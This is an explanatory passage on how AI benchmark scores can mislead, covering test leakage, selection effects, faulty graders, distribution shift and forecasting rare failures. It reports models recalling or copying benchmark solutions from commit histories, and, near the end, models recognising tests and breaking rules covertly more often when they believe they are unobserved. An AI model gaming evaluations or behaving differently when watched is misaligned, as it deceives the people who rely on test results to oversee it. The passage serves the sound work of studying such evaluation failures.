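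Qin and colleagues repeated part of this with one attempt per task. An automatic judge found hidden rules in K3.1 Pro's work on 9 of 63 tasks, against 1 of 63 for K3. When they wrote the start of each model's reasoning and had it list its instructions, the counts rose to 34 of 66 for K3.1 Pro and 6 of 66 for K3. Some of these cases could be good guesses. For example, one task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, and the model listed all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, but music textbooks give standard ranges for those voices. The difference between the two models is harder to explain by guessing. The edited file is even better evidence, because nobody would guess a rule that the task contradicts.

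### Choosing the best of many models

A test can mislead even if no item enters the training data, because developers produce many versions of a model and keep the one that scores highest. Suppose 20 versions all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the developer runs each on 500 items. The standard error is 1.8 points, and the highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean. The selected version is therefore expected to score about 83.3% on the test but 80% on new items. There is about a 40% chance that at least one version's 95% confidence interval lies entirely above the true accuracy.

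The effect is smaller when the versions tend to miss the same items. If their item scores have a correlation of 0.5, the winner scores about 82.4%. The effect also shrinks with the square root of the number of items. A developer who lists the versions in advance can allow for it. For 100 versions and 500 items, Hoeffding's bound covers all of them at once with a margin of 9.1 points, compared with 6.1 for a single version.

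That allowance fails when the developer uses earlier scores to build later models. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, gave an extreme example, which works like this for a test of 500 yes-or-no questions:

1. Fill in 101 answer sheets at random and get a score for each.
2. Reverse every answer on any sheet that scores below 50%.
3. Answer each question by majority vote of the sheets.

After the second step, each sheet is right on about 51.8% of the items. The vote combines these small advantages and scores about 64%, compared with about 56% for the best single sheet. The vote would get 50% on any other questions. No developer works this way on purpose, but tuning a prompt or a training recipe against the same test for months uses the same feedback.

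*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes how an organiser can limit the damage from reusing a test set. The organiser keeps the test items secret and compares each model's score on them with its score on the training data. If the two differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, the organiser reports only the training score, so the developer learns almost nothing about the test items. If they differ by more, the organiser reports the test score with random noise added. The number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of scores requested, and roughly with the square root of the number of times the two scores differ by more than the threshold. In a simulation with random labels, where no method can beat 50%, ordinary reuse of a test set produced apparent accuracies above 60%, while this procedure reported about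 50%.

The method needs secret items and a training score comparable with the test score. Public benchmarks for language models rarely have either. A simpler protection is to choose the model using one test and measure it on another that was not used to choose it.

### Rebuilt tests: ImageNet and GSM1k

Researchers had compared models on the same 50,000 labelled ImageNet photographs for years, which made ImageNet the obvious place to check whether reusing a test set distorts results. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new images using the original procedure and ran existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the models hardly changed.

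Reuse is a poor explanation for that pattern. At 75% accuracy, the standard error on 50,000 images is about 0.2 points, so picking the best of 1,000 equally good models would inflate the score by only about 0.6 points. The models with the highest original scores also tended to lose the least, whereas reuse should have helped the newest models most, since they came after the most rounds of selection.

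Much of the fall came from the new images being harder. The team had asked crowd workers whether each image showed the named object, and tried to match the share who said yes between the new and original tests. There was no fall on a version of the new test that used the images with the highest agreement. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching. Because only a few workers rated each image, some unclear images got high ratings by luck, and the team selected them. After correcting for this, only about 3.6 of the original 11.7 points remained unexplained. This is the same mistake as picking the best of 20 models, applied to images.

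Hugh Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) also built a new test set, for school mathematics, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their GSM1k contains about 1,200 new problems in the style of GSM8K. People wrote the problems without help from language models, and the team matched the two sets on the share of problems that people solve, the number of steps and the size of the answers. Some model families, such as Phi and Mistral, scored lower on the new problems than on GSM8K at almost every size, while the leading models of the time lost little. Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, give the largest gap between the two sets as 8%.

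Harder problems would have lowered most models' scores, and selection by score should have lowered the top scorers' results. Leakage causes a drop for the models whose training data contained the test. Hugh Zhang and colleagues also found that models with a higher probability of generating GSM8K problems word for word tended to have larger gaps, again suggesting leakage. The correlation was moderate, so there could be another cause, such as training on many imitation GSM8K problems. Qin and colleagues use the term "benchmaxxing" for optimising for a benchmark in this way, without training on its items.

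The ImageNet results therefore suggest that years of reuse do little harm when the test is large. They are less reassuring about a test of 100 items, where selection can add several points to a score. They also don't measure the effect of leakage, which can give one model a large advantage however big the test is.

### Slightly changed tasks

Altering existing items takes less work than writing new ones. MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published in October 2026, changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE and updates the reference solutions and tests to match. A changed task might require lowercase filenames, for example. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, DeepSWE's makers wrote its 113 tasks from scratch and never contributed them to the real software projects, to keep the solutions out of training data.

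Lo and Lo reported sharp drops for many agents, and Qin and colleagues reran the comparison on two of them. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell 13.3 points, from 75.8% on the original 89 tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell 15.8 points, from 83.8% to 68.0%. Each agent made four attempts at every original task and two at every changed one.

Chance might explain the smaller drop. If repeated attempts at a task always gave the same result, and we ignored the pairing of original and changed tasks, the 95% margins of error would be about 13.4 points for DeepSeek and 12.3 for Kimi. The true margins are probably narrower, because attempts vary and the tasks are paired, but calculating them requires the results for each task.

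Qin and colleagues suggest that the agents may have overfitted to the original benchmark. The changed tasks could also be harder, because an added requirement gives an agent one more thing to get wrong. In that case, even an agent that had never seen DeepSWE would lose points. The two drops are similar in size, which we would expect either from extra difficulty or from similar exposure to the original tasks. Every agent in the main results could have seen those tasks, so the results can't separate the two explanations.

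*EsoLang-Bench* shows that scores can drop sharply without any leaked items. Sharma and Chopra gave models the same 80 programming problems in different languages. The best models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript, but no model got above about 11% in five deliberately awkward languages, such as Brainfuck, which has only eight commands, with up to five rounds of feedback. Writing programs in these languages was much harder and the models had seen far fewer examples of them, so the 89-point difference is a very poor measure of memorised answers.

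### Faulty items and graders

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 bugs and feature requests from open-source Python projects. The model sees the description and the code but not the tests, and must pass all the tests to get credit. Three engineers checked each item before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 items that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each item, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited items, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution need not share. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description, so a correct fix under any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the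 description left out. In one item, the description covered only one of the three bugs tested.

The 59.4% applies only to items that o3 found hard, and amounts to 82 items, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If none of them could be solved from the description alone, a perfect programmer would score at most about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so bad items would account for much of the remaining room for improvement.

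Faulty items can also expose leakage, because a model that passes an unfair test may have been trained on information about it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One task's tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning included the detail that the project had added it around version 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 probe three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns per item. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some items, and Google's model did so in one case when given only the item's ID. OpenAI gave examples but no count, so the published evidence does not fully support its conclusion that rising scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark.

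An audit of failed items can't find graders that are too lenient. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, had project maintainers review 296 AI-written solutions to SWE-bench tasks. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests. Some of the rejections concerned style, but many of the solutions did not fix the problem. The maintainers also approved only 68% of the human-written fixes that the projects had already adopted. After adjusting for the maintainers' strictness, METR still found that acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores.

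OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Its makers had tried to prevent leakage by using code under licences that discourage commercial use and, for one part, private code from start-ups, as Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* explains. Within eight months the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, as its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents under human supervision confirmed 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate review by five engineers per task put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports another audit of the full set, which found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

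In another audit, Datacurve, the company behind the rival DeepSWE, put the graders' error rates at 8% false positives and 25% false negatives. If this means that the graders pass 8% of wrong solutions and fail 25% of correct ones, a model that solves 80% of the tasks will score 0.75 × 80% + 0.08 × 20% = 61.6%. A model that solves 60% will score 48.2%, so a true gap of 20 points appears as a gap of about 13. A tester who knows both error rates can recover the true solve rate by subtracting 8 points from the score and dividing by 0.67.

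But applying that correction to the top score of 80.3% gives 108%. The error rates must have been different for the highest-scoring models, and a single correction for all models would hide this. Those models must have passed unfair tests more often or benefited more from lenient ones. They may have guessed the hidden requirements from the surrounding code, or recalled or found the original solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which publishes model rankings, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

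### Deciding which score to use

A tester with an old benchmark score and doubts about it can proceed as follows.

1. **Write fresh items by the same recipe.** Use the same sources, instructions to authors, screening and grader, keep the items private, and run the chosen model on them once. With 500 old and 500 new items and a score near 85%, a difference of less than about 4.4 points could be chance.
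2. **Change some old items so that the old answer becomes wrong.** Then look at the errors as well as the score. A model that gives the old answer to a changed question is probably recalling it, whereas extra difficulty should produce a variety of mistakes.
3. **Search for verbatim recall.** Let a base model continue past its answer, or ask an assistant for details that its prompt does not contain. A long exact match is strong evidence of leakage, but finding none proves little.
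4. **Read a random sample of both passes and failures.** Reading only the failures misses lenient graders.

Fresh items protect against leakage only until somebody publishes them. In *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose generating a new private test from recent scientific papers every six months, using it once and then releasing it so that others can check the results. They measure overestimation by comparing scores on public and private tests in the same field. But their private questions ask models to reorder sentences, fill gaps and choose the next passage. A model may score lower on these tasks than on an ordinary benchmark even if it has never seen the benchmark's answers, so the comparison is weaker evidence than GSM1k's.

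A tester can check whether new or changed items are harder by giving both sets to people, or to models whose training ended before the old test was published. Suppose the model under test falls from 85% to 70% on changed items, and an older model that can't have seen the test falls from 60% to 50%. The older model's 10-point drop leaves 5 of the newer model's 15 points unexplained. But the same change in difficulty moves a score less when it is near 100%, so it is better to compare odds. The older model's odds of success fell from 1.5 to 1, a factor of two thirds. Applying that factor to the newer model's odds predicts a score of 79%, which leaves 9 points unexplained. Since points and odds give different answers, the comparison works best with several older models that are nearly as good as the one under test.

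If the fresh items are as difficult as the old ones, the tester should use the fresh score, with its own interval, whatever caused the old score to be higher. If the fresh items are harder, the tester should say that the score applies to a harder population. When only changed items are available and the older models' scores fall by as much as the new model's, the new model's old score may still be valid for the original kind of task. If the new model's score falls by more, its old score should not be used for unseen items.

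If there are no fresh or changed items, the tester can report the score with known leaked items marked wrong. This is a cautious figure, though undetected leaks could still inflate it. The tester should remove faulty items for every model, under a rule fixed before anyone sees which model benefits. The new score then covers only the kinds of task that remain.

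## Inputs from a different source than the test set

A clean, well-graded test still measures a model only on inputs from the test's source. Users may send the same kinds of input in different proportions, or send kinds that aren't in the test. If only the proportions differ, the tester can correct the score with simple arithmetic.

### Reweighting the score

Suppose 90% of a test's questions are short and 10% are long. A model gets 95% of the short ones right and 60% of the long ones, so its score is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%. If customers ask short and long questions equally often, a better estimate of its accuracy in use is 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%.

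Statisticians call this reweighting. Each test item gets a weight equal to its kind's share of inputs in use divided by its kind's share of the test set.

| Kind of question | Share of test | Share of use | Weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 90% | 50% | 0.56 | 95% |
| Long | 10% | 50% | 5 | 60% |

The new estimate is less precise because half of it now depends on just 50 long questions. If results varied equally on both kinds of question, the tester would need about 2.8 times as many items to match the precision of a test with the right mix. This factor is the average weight of the inputs in use, 0.5 × 0.56 + 0.5 × 5. In this example, results vary more on long questions, so the factor is about 4.3. The 95% interval is 77.5% plus or minus 6.9 points, compared with 3.3 points for 500 questions split evenly. Adding 400 long questions would narrow it to 2.5 points, but adding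 400 questions from the old source would narrow it only to 5.1.

Reweighting by length also assumes that the long questions in the test are like the customers' long questions. If the test's are long because they quote an article and the customers' are long because they make several requests at once, the 60% may not apply. (Questions longer than any in the test are a separate problem.)

Now suppose that 10% of requests include a photograph of a handwritten page, which no test item did, and that the rest are still half short and half long. The tested kinds contribute 0.9 × 77.5% = 69.8%. The photographs could add 0 to 10 percentage points, so the model's accuracy in use is between 69.8% and 79.8%, before allowing for sampling error. Testing more short and long questions would not narrow that range. Reweighting the results would not help either, because the weight for photographs is their share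 of requests divided by their share of the test set, which is zero.

Reweighting therefore works only if every kind of input in the target population had some chance of entering the test, a condition called overlap. Without overlap, the tester needs an assumption or new items. Assuming that photographs are at least as hard as long questions would lower the top of the range to 75.8%. Testing 50 photographs would narrow the range more, reducing the uncertainty they contribute from ±5 points to at most about ±1.4.

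### Covering several populations with one test

A developer may need to know how well a model does in each of 20 hospitals, or for each of 20 groups of customers. Wu and colleagues call each such population an environment and ask how many items a tester needs to estimate the model's error rate in each of m environments to within ε.

If the m environments have nothing in common, the number of test items needed is on the order of m/ε², so the tester can do little better than test each environment separately. The proof uses a model whose error rate in each environment is either 50% + 2ε or 50% − 2ε, depending on a separate coin toss. Results from one environment give no information about the others, and determining the outcome of each toss takes on the order of 1/ε² items. For ε = 5 percentage points, 1/ε² is 400, so 20 environments need some multiple of 8,000 items. Estimating only the worst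 error rate is no easier, because the tester doesn't know beforehand which environment is worst.

Environments that overlap can share items. Let pᵢ(z) be the probability of input z in environment i, and let q(z) be its probability in a test that the tester designs. The chi-squared divergence measures how badly the test's mix suits the environment:

χ²(pᵢ‖q) = Σ q(z) · (pᵢ(z)/q(z) − 1)²

It is zero when the two mixes are identical, and 1 + χ² is the factor of 2.8 from the example of short and long questions. The chi-squared radius V of a set of environments comes from choosing the test mix that suits the worst-served environment best:

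V = min over q of (max over i of χ²(pᵢ‖q))

Suppose 90% of one customer group's questions are short, compared with 50% of another's. A test designed for the first group needs the factor of 2.8 to cover the second. But a test with 70% short questions needs a factor of only 1.19 to cover either group, so V = 0.19. In the worst case, m environments share no inputs, the best test mixes them equally, and 1 + V = m.

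Wu and colleagues prove that a number of items on the order of (1 + V) · log(m/δ)/ε² is enough to get every environment's error rate right to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof goes roughly like this:

1. Draw items from the best mix q. For environment i, multiply each error (0 or 1) by the weight pᵢ(z)/q(z). The expected value of the weighted errors is the model's error rate in that environment, because the q's cancel.
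2. No error exceeds 1, so the variance of a weighted error is at most the average squared weight. That average equals 1 + χ²(pᵢ‖q), which is at most 1 + V.
3. Divide the items into blocks of about 8(1 + V)/ε² each. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often an average can stray far given its variance, a block's average misses by more than ε with probability at most 1/8.
4. Use the median of the block averages. It misses by more than ε only if at least half the blocks do, and the chance of that shrinks exponentially as the number of blocks grows. A number of blocks proportional to log(m/δ) brings it down to δ/m for each environment, and so to δ for all of them together.

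The median is there because a few items with huge weights could ruin a plain average.

They also prove that a tester who draws items from a fixed mix can't do much better, provided no weight is extreme. The condition matters when, for example, an environment puts 0.1% of its probability on inputs that make up one billionth of the test. This raises χ² to about 1,000, but those inputs can change the error rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. A sensible tester would leave them out and widen the range by 0.1 points, as with the photographs.

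The theorem assumes that the tester knows the weight of every input. A company may know what share of its requests are long, but it doesn't know the probability of any particular request, so in practice it can only reweight broad categories. The guarantee also covers only average error rates, and the same paper proves that no comparable guarantee is possible in general for claims about every input.

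### Bounds from the distance between two sources

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) note in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that most theoretical work on distribution shift tries to bound the change in performance using a measure of distance between the old and new inputs. The simplest measure is total variation, the most that the probability of any set of inputs can differ between the two populations. If every item score lies between 0 and 1, the average scores on the two populations can't differ by more than their total variation.

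For tests with 90% and 50% short questions, the total variation is 0.4. A score of 91.5% on the first test therefore guarantees only an accuracy of at least 51.5% on the second, where the actual accuracy is 77.5%. The bound is loose because it allows for a model that is always right on the kind of input that became rarer and always wrong on the kind that became more common. In this example, the model's accuracy is only 35 points higher on short questions than on long ones, so the drop is 0.4 × 35 = 14 points.

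The bound is usually uninformative for free text. Hardly any customer request matches a test prompt word for word, so the total variation distance between the two sources is close to 1, and the bound then allows any accuracy.

The bound is useful over small distances. Wu and colleagues use it to extend their theorem to infinitely many environments, by estimating the error rate in a finite selection and applying each estimate to nearby environments. For example, if the share of short questions could be anywhere from 50% to 90%, a tester could estimate accuracy for mixes with 55%, 65%, 75% and 85% short questions. Every possible mix is within 5 points of one of these, so using the nearest estimate adds at most 5 points of error.

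### Accuracy on the line

A bound based on total variation has to hold for every possible model, but the models that people actually train are much more regular. *Accuracy on the Line* (John Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared the accuracy of many image models on a familiar source and on a new one. The two accuracies had a strong, almost linear correlation for variants of ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (another set of labelled pictures), satellite images and wildlife photographs. This held across different model designs, training settings, amounts of data and lengths of training, and the relation was more precise than existing theory would predict. The rebuilt ImageNet test fits the same pattern, since it lowered the scores but hardly changed the ranking.

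A tester can use the line to predict a model's accuracy on the new inputs from its accuracy on the old test. Suppose two earlier models scored 70% and 80% on the old test, and 55% and 67% on the new inputs. The line through these points is new = 1.2 × old − 29, so a model that scores 85% on the old test should score about 73% on the new inputs. A real fit needs more than two models, and their scatter around the line gives a rough margin of error.

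Fitting the line requires correct answers for the new inputs, which the tester may not have. Baek and colleagues avoided the need for them by measuring how often pairs of models give the same answer. When accuracies lie on a line, agreement rates lie on nearly the same line. If one pair of models agrees on 75% of the old inputs and 61% of the new ones, and another pair agrees on 85% and 73%, the line is again new = 1.2 × old − 29. The method works only if the accuracies lie on a line.

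Models' accuracy on a test set is not always strongly correlated with their accuracy on inputs from a different source. John Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations for some artificial distortions of CIFAR-10 and for images of tissue samples from different hospitals. A single line can also fit poorly when the models were trained in different ways. *LCA-on-the-Line* (Shi, Gare and colleagues, 2024) compared 36 models trained on labelled ImageNet pictures with 39 trained on pictures and text. The models trained with text often did better on unfamiliar pictures than a line fitted to the other models would have predicted.

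A different measurement on the old test predicted accuracy well for both groups. Shi and colleagues measured how far each wrong answer was from the right one in a hierarchy of concepts, rather than counting mistakes. Mistaking a cat for a dog counts as a smaller error than mistaking it for a car. Models with milder mistakes on ImageNet tended to be more accurate on five other image sets. The method suits tests with a fixed list of categories better than tests with open-ended answers.

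### When the line slopes the other way

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found several real datasets where models that do better on inputs from the test set's source do worse on inputs from a different source. They point out that researchers who select models by accuracy on the original source will never see the ones that do best on the new source, and so may not notice the reversal.

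Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, traced negative correlations between accuracy on the old and new sources to a combination of three causes. Some training labels are wrong, the model fits them all exactly, and the inputs contain many nuisance features, meaning details irrelevant to the task. In one experiment, they trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was below five. They gave the digits colours that partly matched the labels, changed some labels at random, and trained until the networks made no errors on the training data. They then tested the networks on digits with correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. Accuracy on the old and new sources rose together when few training labels were wrong, but when many were wrong, accuracy on the new source tended to fall as accuracy on the old source rose.

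They repeated this with more than 400 models trained on satellite images, in which the region partly predicted the label. The correlation was negative when half the labels were subject to random changes and the models fitted every label. It was positive with clean labels, and positive but weaker when the models had noisy labels but did not fit them all.

To reproduce an image's wrong label, a model has to rely on some irrelevant detail of that image. This may do little harm on other images from the same source, but it causes errors when a new source changes those details. More training data can make the problem worse, because if the percentage of wrong labels stays the same, the model has more of them to memorise. In simulations with noisy labels, larger datasets improved accuracy on the old source but reduced it on the new one.

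Sanyal and colleagues also prove a bound for a simple classifier that adds up weighted features and answers "yes" if the total is above zero. Suppose the shift leaves the relevant features alone but moves the nuisance features, on average, in the direction that lowers the total. Let k be the number of nuisance features the classifier uses, τ and M the smallest and largest sizes of their weights, γ the average push against the right answer per unit of weight, σ the spread of the shift and C the largest total for any "yes" input. If C is at most τγk, and the features shift independently, the chance that a "yes" turns into a "no" is at least 1 − exp(−Γ), where

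Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

With all weights equal to 1, γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 2, the classifier gets at least 36% of these inputs wrong if it uses 10 nuisance features, and at least 98% if it uses 40, because the small effects of the individual features add up.

These experiments used image classifiers. Language models train on most of their text only a few times, so they probably don't memorise every wrong label in it. Fine-tuning a language model for many passes over a small, carelessly labelled dataset is closer to the conditions of the experiments.

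The easiest way to check a line's prediction is to test the model on a small sample of new inputs with known correct answers. If the line predicts 73% accuracy and the model gets 55 out of 100 right, the tester should discard the prediction, because the 95% interval for the model's accuracy is 45% to 64%.

### Predicting one benchmark from others

Researchers have tried to predict language models' scores on whole benchmarks from their scores on other benchmarks. In *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, Amin (2026) fitted one line to 34 recent models to predict GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) from SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software), and got GPQA = 0.513 × SWE + 46.4. For a model that scores 80% on SWE-bench, this predicts 87.4% on GPQA, with a 95% prediction interval of plus or minus 16.2 points, or from 71% to the maximum of 100%. When Amin predicted each developer's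 models from a line fitted to the other developers' models, the average error was 9.2 points, ranging from 6.5 for OpenAI's models to 12.4 for Anthropic's. These errors are too large for a single coding score to replace a science test.

Using more benchmarks helps. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which filled 23.3% of the possible combinations. Their method, BenchPress, works in four steps:

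1. Convert each percentage score s to log(s/(100 − s)), which spreads out scores near 0 and 100. On this scale, going from 90% to 95% is as big a step as going from 50% to 68%.
2. Put all the benchmarks on a common scale, with the same average and spread.
3. Fit each missing score as a general level, plus an adjustment for the model, plus an adjustment for the benchmark, plus a correction. The correction uses two numbers for each model and two for each benchmark, which it multiplies in pairs and adds.
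4. Convert the result back to a percentage.

The two numbers are latent abilities, which the method infers from the pattern of scores rather than measuring directly. In a separate analysis of the completed table, the first factor tracked general capability, and the second separated coding and long documents from competition mathematics and web research.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos used two factors in BenchPress because Soft-Impute, a standard method for filling in incomplete tables, predicted hidden scores most accurately with two and less accurately with more. They also argue that two are enough because two factors explain over 90% of the variation in the largest complete blocks of the table. This is weaker evidence because the blocks are tiny. One has 13 benchmarks but only six models, and five factors would fit any such block perfectly.

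When they hid half of each model's known scores, the median error on the hidden half was 4.6 points. They also predicted scores for 27 models using only older models, which is closer to real use, and report a median error of 4.83 points after revealing five of the new model's scores and 2.57 after revealing ten. These figures are easy to misread because they include every revealed score as a prediction with zero error. If a model has 25 scores and ten are revealed, the median of the 25 errors is only the third smallest of the 15 real ones. The figure of 3.93 points for a selected set of five benchmarks has the same problem, and they chose that set using the same table.

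Predicted scores put two models in the right order on a benchmark 92% of the time when the true scores were at least five points apart, and 84% of the time over all pairs. Errors tended to be larger when:

- the benchmark had scores for few models, or its scores varied widely;
- no other benchmark had closely correlated results;
- the model had few known scores, or no similar model was in the table;
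- the table contained only much older models.

A second program estimated the reliability of each prediction from signs like these and from disagreement between methods, and it could identify the more reliable ones. The 20% of predictions it rated most reliable had a median error of 1.8 points.

GPT-5.5 was given the same task, along with the scores of five similar models. Its median error was 4.7 points when the names of models and benchmarks were hidden, about the same as BenchPress's, and 3.5 points when they were visible. GPT-5.5 may have memorized some published scores, so the lower error may not carry over to models released after its training.

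BenchPress predicted higher-scoring models more accurately than lower-scoring ones, but that doesn't show how well such methods predict scores above the range used for fitting. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) tested this with results for 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks. For each task, Kearns fitted its relation to the other tasks on the lowest 80% of its scores, then predicted the top 20%. On a transformed scale, the mean squared error was 1.16 for Kearns's model, which estimates abilities partly from model size, 1.47 for a standard statistical summary of the other scores, and 3.56 for size alone. The average errors were smaller on the lower-scoring models used for fitting, at 0.86, 0.91 and 1.70, although the error of Kearns's model was larger at the top on only six of the 19 tasks. The difference between the first two methods could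 easily be chance, and most of it comes from a single task about reconstructing a person's schedule. Results on other tasks were clearly more useful for prediction than model size alone.

Some benchmark scores are hard to predict even with a lot of data. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a 95% interval for each prediction, and nearly all the intervals contained the observed scores. The intervals were narrow for most benchmarks but wide for GPQA and for MuSR, a test of multistep reasoning. Most of the width came from variation that the paper's statistical model can't account for, so fitting that model on more data would not narrow the intervals much.

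*Beyond Scores* (2026) estimates 41 models' abilities on one mathematics benchmark and uses those estimates to predict which items each model will solve on another. The average AUC was between 0.77 and 0.86. AUC is the probability that the method gives a randomly chosen item the model solves a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen item it fails, so guessing gives 0.5. This accuracy is useful, but all the benchmarks were about mathematics, and the comparison methods did no better than guessing.

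BenchPress and Amin's line can predict scores on a benchmark only if other models already have scores on it. A company could apply the same approach to its own work by grading several earlier models on a sample of real requests and treating the results as another benchmark.

### When a model can tell that it is being tested

A shift can also arise because a model responds differently when its input looks like a test. Suppose a model breaks its developer's rules in 0.1% of the conversations it classifies as tests and 2% of those it classifies as real. It classifies 80% of test conversations as tests, but only 10% of real ones. The violation rate will be 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 2% = 0.48% on the test and 0.1 × 0.1% + 0.9 × 2% = 1.81% in real use, nearly four times as high.

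A tester who knew how the model had classified each conversation could reweight the results and recover the 1.81%, but would need about four times as many items. If the model recognised every test conversation as a test, the tests would give no information about the 90% of real conversations that it classifies as real, and the violation rate in use could be anything from 0.01% to 90.01%.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, measured how well models can tell test inputs from real ones. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to identify which came from tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a group of people. By that measure, the models of the time could not fully separate the two kinds of input, but the measurement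 needs to be repeated for newer models.

Models also sometimes say, without being asked, that they might be in a test. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that the model did so in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor. This figure may understate how often the model recognized a test, because a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

A model's recognition that it is being tested matters for extrapolation only if it changes the model's behaviour. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, altered models' written reasoning to make them more or less aware of being tested. Covert rule-breaking became less common when awareness increased and more common when it decreased. A low rate of violations in a test that models can recognise is therefore weak evidence that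 the rate will be low in actual use.

One remedy is to take test inputs from real use. OpenAI's *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (2025) describes removing identifying details from past conversations, having a new model write the next reply, and grading that reply. These inputs look real, and a random sample of them has the right mix of requests without reweighting.

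The method still leaves some distribution shift. The earlier replies in each conversation came from an older model, and the user never responds to the new one. If the original conversation involved tools, the tester has to simulate them, which may reveal that the conversation is a test. Customers may also start using a more capable model for new kinds of work, which last month's conversations don't include.

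## Rare failures: from thousands of tests to millions of uses

A random sample of real requests has the right mix, but it is small. A company might test a model on 3,000 requests and then serve a million a month. If one request in 10,000 leads to a dangerous answer, the test has a 74% chance of finding none, and the model will give about 100 dangerous answers in the first month.

### The rule of three

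If a model fails on a share p of requests, it passes all n independent random tests with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this probability 5%, since passing every test would be even less likely at any higher failure rate. Taking natural logarithms gives n·log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is approximately −p, so the limit is p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

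After 3,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or 1,000 expected failures in a million uses. The true rate may be much lower, or zero. The table gives the number of tests without a failure needed for stronger claims about a million uses, all at 95% confidence.

| Claim about a million uses | Highest failure rate allowed | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1,000 expected failures | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
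| At most one expected failure | 1 in a million | 3 million |
| At least a 90% chance of no failure | 1 in 9.5 million | 28 million |
| At least a 95% chance of no failure | 1 in 19.5 million | 58 million |

One expected failure still means a 63% chance of at least one, which is why the last two rows are so much more demanding.

A single failure during testing raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. The rule doesn't apply if the developer fixes that failure and reruns the same requests, because they are no longer a fresh sample. It also doesn't apply to 300 requests run ten times each. The rule covers only failures that the grader notices.

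To get a better limit than this, a tester has to measure something more informative than passes and failures, or assume something about how failures are distributed.

### Forecasting from elicitation probabilities

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer shows the behaviour in question. A pass-or-fail test with one answer per prompt can hardly distinguish a probability of one in a thousand from one in a billion. But if the behaviour is defined as producing one particular sentence, a tester with access to the model's word probabilities can calculate the elicitation probability without sampling any answers.

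The forecast works like this:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each of m test prompts.
2. Convert each p to a score ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises with p and has no upper limit, so extending a line through the scores can never predict a probability above 1.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate the survival probability S(ψ) for each, meaning the share of all prompts in the target population with a higher score. The usual estimate for the i-th highest of m scores is i/(m + 1).
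4. Fit a straight line to these ten points: log S(ψ) = aψ + b. The slope a is negative.
5. Extend the line to the score that only one prompt in n exceeds, and use it as the forecast for the worst of n prompts.

At that score, call it Q, the survival probability is 1/n. Substituting it into the line gives −log n = aQ + b, and therefore

Q = −(log n + b)/a

Jones and colleagues make a sign error, printing log n − b instead of log n + b. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) give the correct version in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, which later tested the method. The score Q converts back to a probability as p = exp(−exp(−Q)).

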